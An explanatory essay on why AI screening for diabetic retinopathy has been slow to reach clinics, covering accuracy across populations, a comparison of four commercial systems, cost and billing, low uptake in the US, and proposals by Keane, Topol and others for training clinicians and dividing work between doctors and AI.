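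### The AI chasm

Keane and Topol also say that clinical researchers underestimate the "AI chasm", the gap between a scientifically sound algorithm and its use in real-world care. An algorithm that works on a small dataset from one population may do worse on other people, or on images from another camera. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* describes one retinopathy system that scored 0.936 on its main dataset and between 0.889 and 0.983 on ten others. The score is the probability that the software ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

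Developers also have to turn research code into a medical device, which typically means rewriting it from scratch under a formal quality system. Keane and Topol think most clinicians cannot afford this without a commercial partner.

Keane's work with DeepMind illustrates the problem. Moorfields shared a million retinal images with the company, and in 2018 the team reported in *Nature Medicine* that its algorithm assessed OCT scans for macular disease about as well as leading specialists. In a February 2025 interview, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025), Keane said that six years later the algorithm "is still not in routine use".

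Keane's explanation is mostly about money and responsibility. Someone has to rewrite and document the code, run studies in different regions and support customers, and a public hospital is badly placed to do that or to face a lawsuit from a patient abroad. If developers claim the software runs on any OCT machine, regulators will want evidence for every machine, and Keane admits that these systems are "quite brittle". This makes IDx-DR's restriction to a single camera seem more reasonable, because a company that supports only one camera has far less to prove.

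Keane also told Jones that the National Health Service will not pay without strong evidence of better health or lower costs. The lack of evidence on outcomes is therefore one reason an accurate algorithm does not reach clinics.

### How much products differ

Clinics have had little evidence for comparing systems before buying one, because developers usually test their products separately, on different patients. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a rare test of four commercial systems on the same 2,068 photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro screening programme. The developers had not used any of these photographs in training. Graders working within the English screening programme found referable disease in 379 of the 689 people. The last two columns convert the percentages into numbers of people.

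| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | False alarms, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

Ophtai missed more than twice as many people as Medios. But ranking the systems by specificity reverses their order by sensitivity, as one would expect if the companies had mainly chosen different thresholds. The choice matters less for proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous disease, because three of the systems flagged all 93 people who had it and SELENA+ missed one.

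The best threshold depends on the clinic. More than half of these patients had referable disease, so false alarms were a minority of referrals. If SELENA+ performed the same way in a clinic where 12% of patients had the disease, only about a third of its referrals would be correct. The products also differ in which cameras they support and whether they work without an internet connection, which may determine which one a rural programme chooses.

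These four systems may not be typical, because a company that expects a poor result has a reason not to take part. The researchers started with 26, and several developers declined or did not reply.

### Cameras, staff and payment

In 2018, Keane and Topol doubted that primary care would adopt IDx-DR, partly because the camera cost $18,000 and needed someone to operate it.

Clinics may now have a workable way to staff the screening. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* relays a company's description of AEYE-DS in Epic, a widely used patient-record system. By that account, a nurse or medical assistant takes one picture per eye with a portable camera, and the result appears in the patient's record in under a minute. In the Tanzanian trial, the screening team also did this work, but its members handled the counselling as well.

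Payment is harder. The AMA created a billing code for AI retinal exams in January 2021, and Medicare's national rate was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. At that rate, a clinic needs 394 exams to recover the price of an $18,000 camera, not counting software or staff time. KFF Health News describes a group of clinics that did about 700 exams in a year. At Medicare's rate, those exams would bring in about $32,000, enough for one camera but not two. Some countries have no rate. AJMC (2026) reports that a Canadian cost study had to use the American one.

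American clinics have rarely used AI exams to detect diabetic retinopathy. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues searched the records of nearly five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organizations. Only 3,440 of them, less than 0.1%, had an AI exam between 2021 and 2023. Use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

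Over the same period, traditional remote imaging, in which a person reads the pictures, grew by 185%, though from a very low level. It also needs a camera and an operator, so the two obstacles Keane and Topol named cannot be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues also mention limited awareness and the difficulty of fitting AI into clinics' routines, and a shortage of trained staff probably contributes.

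Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted 14,133 paid uses of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Use rose about twentyfold, but 10,575 of the services were for a single type of heart-scan analysis, which leaves at most 3,558 retinal exams. Medicare claims for AI services also grew quickly, and Manatt likewise found that heart disease accounted for the most patients.

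All of these figures stop at the end of 2023, and use may have grown since. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR, but that figure does not measure how many patients the clinics test. Keane and Topol's doubts about uptake were justified at least through 2023. Their mammography example had suggested the opposite danger, that a technology would spread without good evidence that it helped, as CAD did when it reached most Medicare screening mammograms within ten years. AI retinal screening had barely spread more than five years after the FDA's decision, even as evidence in its favour grew.

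Keane and Topol suggested that patients might avoid both a dedicated camera and an appointment by photographing their own retinas with a smartphone and having software in the cloud read the pictures. Patients would probably need eye drops or infrared light to do this. Smartphones have since become screening tools, but it is mainly staff who use them. In the Dominican programme that Kemp and colleagues studied, patients still came to a primary care facility. Self-examination at home would also remove the face-to-face conversation, which may partly explain why the Tanzanian patients went to the specialist.

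## What clinicians should be taught

Keane and Topol end their 2018 commentary by saying that health professionals must become more familiar with AI so that they use it appropriately. As a rough guide, they say deep learning works best on tasks that reduce a large amount of data to a simple classification, as long as the data are likely to stay much the same for years. Retinal screening fits, because a photograph contains millions of pixels and the family doctor only needs to know whether to refer the patient. A clinician who knows this can usefully ask whether a new camera or a different group of patients will produce pictures unlike the ones a product's software learned from.

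### From students to the whole workforce

A few months earlier, Liu, Keane and Denniston (2018) had urged medicine to prepare the next generation of doctors for a health system that uses AI, "bringing their humanity to the machine–patient interface". Their article, *Time to regenerate*, appeared online on 12 April 2018, one day after the FDA's decision on IDx-DR.

Training only future doctors would change practice slowly, since most of the doctors who would encounter AI in the following decade had already qualified. The Topol Review, the 2019 report on the NHS workforce that Topol led, had a remit that ran from the selection of students to the lifelong learning of current staff, according to Health Education England's *About the Topol Review*. The Review predicted that 90% of NHS jobs would require some digital skills within 20 years. The PHG Foundation, a British health policy group, highlighted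 the Review's recommendation that staff get protected time to learn outside their clinical duties, and asked how anyone beyond "exceptional enthusiasts" could learn without it.

The NHS acted on part of this. By February 2023, about 100 people had held a Topol fellowship in digital healthcare and more than 400 had earned a diploma in digital health leadership, according to Health Education England's progress report, *Topol Review* (2023). These numbers are small for a service with over 1.2 million staff in England, but general online courses reached far more people.

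Keane and Topol devoted an essay to the subject in April 2021, *AI-facilitated health care requires education of clinicians*. Topol's announcement at Links Medicus describes it as a review of the need for such education. In their 2018 commentary, they had written that professionals had a duty to become familiar with AI. The 2021 title makes the stronger claim that AI-assisted care requires clinicians to be taught. The timing made sense, at least for retinal screening, because American clinics could by then choose between two authorized systems and bill for the exam.

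### Three levels of training

Keane returned to the question of who should learn what in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?* (Misra, Keane and Hogg, 2024), written with two other British clinicians. AI remains rare in the NHS even though the government has spent hundreds of millions of pounds on it, and they believe a shortage of trained staff is a key reason. Their scheme builds on work by Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab that followed the Topol Review. Health Education England's *Advanced AI education for specific archetypes* separates foundational, product-specific and advanced training. The NHS team deliberately left educators to decide which professions need which type, and Misra and colleagues try to answer that for clinicians.

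They don't think that AI is unique. Doctors already cope with illegible notes and with their own diagnostic errors. But they argue that three features often occur together in medical AI and call for specific skills:

- Opacity means that nobody can fully explain why the software produced a given result. Clinicians can compensate by choosing products with good published evidence and by learning to spot errors that they can't explain.
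- Brittleness means that a product can do well in one hospital and badly in another, or get worse over time in the same place. Somebody has to keep checking it.
- Cultural novelty means that patients and colleagues arrive with strong and sometimes mistaken views about AI, so clinicians need to be comfortable discussing it.

| Who | What they should learn | Who teaches it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
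| All clinicians | Enough to make sense of AI that other people use, in a few hours | Many kinds of clinical educator, who should also make it mandatory | Quality may vary between professions and regions |
| Most clinicians | How to operate the AI products in their own work and limit the risks | The vendor, with input from the hospital or clinic | The vendor may overlook risks specific to that workplace |
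| Some clinicians, the "clinical champions" | How to lead the safe, effective and fair use of AI in their field, and when to call in other experts | Teams of clinical AI experts from several disciplines who know the NHS | Champions are scarce, so vendors may hire them or the NHS may move them to other posts |

The few hours of training for everyone would cover the three features above, the broad reasons for using AI, and the mistaken belief that current products keep learning from patients. Misra and colleagues say most of the rest comes from communication and reasoning skills clinicians already have.

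Regulators already require vendors to train their users, but a company has little incentive to dwell on the patients for whom its product works badly. Although Keane declares paid roles with several companies, including Topcon, he and Topol acknowledge this weakness and want hospitals to help design the training.

Champions need deep knowledge of the disease and a broad grasp of the technical and operational issues. Their work typically begins at least two years before a system goes live, so Misra and colleagues call the supply of champions a "rate-limiting step" for AI in the NHS. This is the most useful part of the scheme because it turns a vague call for education into a staffing decision with a deadline. It is still expert opinion, and the paper reports no test of it.

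### A clinic that adopts retinal screening

If a primary care clinic wanted to offer IDx-DR or a similar program, its champion would spend the first two years choosing a product and preparing the clinic for it. The champion would read the accuracy trials critically, compare their patients with the clinic's own, and work out who will take the photographs and who will pay. The champion would also need to ask the nearest eye clinic whether it can see the extra referrals. A small practice may have nobody who knows enough about retinal disease to do this, so several practices might share a champion with the local eye hospital. A clinic that can copy a neighbour's working programme may not need two years.

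Shortly before the launch, the vendor gives the camera operators a short course and teaches the doctors whom to test and how to act on each result, including a failed test. The clinic has to add what the vendor can't know, such as where to send patients and what to do when patients don't remember earlier eye treatment.

Clinicians elsewhere need only the basics. A hospital doctor who finds a negative retinal test in a patient's record should realise that software may have produced the result and, if so, that it looked for only one disease. An ophthalmologist who suddenly receives more referrals should understand that a screening program also refers some healthy people.

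Monitoring is the hardest part for a small clinic. The table shows a hypothetical clinic that tests 700 people a year, 12% of whom have the disease, using software with a specificity of 90%. It compares a year in which the software works as expected with one in which its sensitivity has dropped by ten percentage points.

| Per 700 patients | Sensitivity 87% | Sensitivity 77% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 84 | 84 |
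| Missed | 11 | 19 |
| Flagged in total | 135 | 126 |
| Misses found by rereading 100 negative results | about 2 | about 3 |

The number of flagged patients would vary by about ten from year to year by chance, so a drop from 135 to 126 would not stand out. A third miss among 100 rereads would not stand out either. A well-trained champion could follow every rule and still overlook a serious decline. Misra and colleagues mention that vendors or the health system could invest in monitoring instead of leaving it to each institution. That looks necessary for primary care, because only pooled results from many clinics would show the problem in time.

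### Time for patients

The Topol Review promised clinicians a "gift of time", meaning that technology should free them to talk to patients. Keane shared this hope but was wary of it. In *Will AI Replace Ophthalmologists?* (2020), Korot, Wagner, Keane and colleagues expected AI to take over collating data, which they said filled most of a doctor's time. But they also pointed out that new technology often fails to deliver the promised efficiency, as electronic health records had shown.

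Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, is more confident that AI will save time, but also more worried about who will benefit. AI programs that write up the conversation during a visit have already saved doctors time and reduced burnout. But administrators could use that time to fit in more patients, which Topol says would be "destructive". He proposes that clinicians bargain together for longer visits. That is probably right, and it means that training can't secure the time, since employers decide how long appointments last. In primary care, retinal screening gives clinic staff an extra task and mainly saves time for eye specialists, who examine fewer people without the disease.

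Topol says that clinicians will need specific training to benefit from AI's accuracy, recognise its drawbacks and promote patients' trust. He also expects AI to do some of the teaching. A program could review the record of a visit and ask the doctor why he interrupted the patient after nine seconds. Topol would not be surprised if such coaching became a condition of renewing a medical licence.

He bases this partly on a review of 15 studies that compared written replies from chatbots and clinicians. In 13 of them, patients found the chatbots more empathetic. In 2020, Korot and colleagues wrote that no algorithm had yet demonstrated empathy, and the 2018 article by Liu, Keane and Denniston described humanity as the doctor's special contribution. Topol doesn't think AI feels empathy, and written replies are weak evidence of how a doctor behaves at the bedside. Still, the finding weakens the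 assumption that doctors will provide the human side of care without being taught to.

### Dividing the work between AI and doctors

Most training assumes that doctors will use AI as an assistant and check its output. Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, questioned that arrangement in a *New York Times* essay of February 2025, quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). They wrote that AI was increasingly outperforming doctors, even those who used it as a tool. They argued that simply handing out the tools "doesn't work" and that medical training would have to cover more than how to operate them.

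That July they proposed a remedy for radiology. Radiologists either ignore AI's suggestions or rely on them too much, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America. Rajpurkar and Topol want to give the doctor and the software separate jobs, and they describe three ways to do it:

- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
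- The radiologist goes first, and AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The department sorts the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

They want pilot programmes to test these models before hospitals rely on them.

Doctors assisted by AI can do better than unassisted doctors and still do worse than AI alone. The case for separate roles is therefore consistent with Topol's 2026 essay, which praises trials in which AI helped doctors. In one, with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. Those trials compared assisted doctors with unassisted ones, while the case for separate roles depends on comparing assisted doctors with AI alone. Medical Economics reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which adding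 AI improved the results when humans were better than AI at the task. When AI was better, adding a human made the results worse than AI's own.

IDx-DR already separates the roles, because the family doctor never interprets the photograph and so has no reading of their own to weigh against the software's. This simplifies the doctor's training, which can leave out how to read a retina and concentrate on whom to test and what to do with each result. The champion's job becomes harder, because deciding which cases the software may handle alone matters more when nobody checks each one. Separating the roles supports the 2024 scheme but moves more of the burden to its top level.

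A more radical proposal would change the curriculum. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted that by 2030 autonomous AI would probably be ready to do some of doctors' cognitive work better than doctors do, according to Advisory Board (2026). The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say AI should remain in a supportive role. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that two of the four authors have a commercial stake in autonomous care and that nearly all the underlying data come from written cases and simulations. It also reports that medical schools still train students for tasks the authors expect AI to take over. If the forecast is even partly right, a course on checking AI's diagnoses could be out of date before its students finish training, while physical examination and communication skills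 would stay useful for longer.

### Does training lead to better use?

Doctors seem to need training in AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of 115 studies, estimated that only 19.6% of doctors and trainees had a high level of knowledge about AI. It is much less clear whether courses help. In *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, Woods, Lyons and colleagues (2026) searched for evaluations of courses up to August 2024 and found 27, with about 2,160 learners in ten countries. They grouped the outcomes by how far they extended beyond the classroom.

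| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Whether learners liked the course or felt they had learned something | 19 |
| Attitudes, such as confidence or willingness to use AI | 21 |
| Knowledge or skills, in a test | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
| Changes in how an organisation provides care | 0 |
| Benefit to patients | 0 |

Some studies measured more than one outcome, and the results were mostly positive. But Woods and colleagues classified none of the studies as randomized, and many relied on learners' self-reports. Even the two studies of behaviour measured whether people went on to AI research, workplace projects or further training, not whether they used a product well. Several studies also counted greater willingness to use AI as a success, whereas Keane and Topol wanted clinicians to use AI appropriately, which sometimes means refusing to use it.

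Of the 27 courses, 44% lasted less than a week, and only a third covered topics such as safe use in practice and critical appraisal. The courses are much more like the first level of the 2024 scheme than the training of champions.

In a small randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors with AI training still accept bad advice from AI. All 44 doctors had completed about 20 hours of training, including how to check AI output critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while those who got sound advice scored about 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the training prevented even worse results, but the errors still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

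Relying on AI may also erode skills that doctors already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. When the doctors worked without the software, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the centres introduced it. This relative fall of about a fifth is roughly as large as the gain from AI assistance that Topol cites from 40 randomized trials of colonoscopy. The study compared two periods and was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

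In retinal screening, the danger of losing skill is smaller for primary care doctors, few of whom read retinal photographs, than for the specialists and graders who do. These specialists and graders would have to take over if an AI system failed. Regular practice without AI might preserve their skill, but it would take more training time.

### Full curricula and safer products

The obvious objection to any new course is a lack of time. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that medical curricula are already crowded, and lack of time was among the most common barriers in the studies that Woods and colleagues reviewed. Only 28 of 93 participants finished one 12-week online course. Under the 2024 scheme, most clinicians would need only a few hours of teaching plus training on the products they use, which partly meets the objection. Some medical schools have found room for AI. Toronto introduces it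 in the first year, and Western University has made some AI teaching mandatory, according to University Affairs, a Canadian magazine on higher education. But a few hours won't be enough to train champions, who will probably need the protected learning time that the Topol Review called for.

Making products safer may also be more effective than teaching people to watch for product faults. IDx-DR's automatic check on photograph quality protects patients even when the camera operator has forgotten the training. A clinic could likewise put the questions about symptoms and earlier treatment on the booking form, so that nobody has to remember whom to exclude. The Pakistani trial strengthens this objection, since even doctors with 20 hours of training followed bad advice.

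Misra and colleagues partly agree, because they want clinicians to design workflows in which the cause of an error matters less. Someone still has to know enough to design these workflows, choose the product and notice when the local eye clinic falls behind on referrals. When money for training is short, it should therefore go to champions and shared monitoring before longer general courses.
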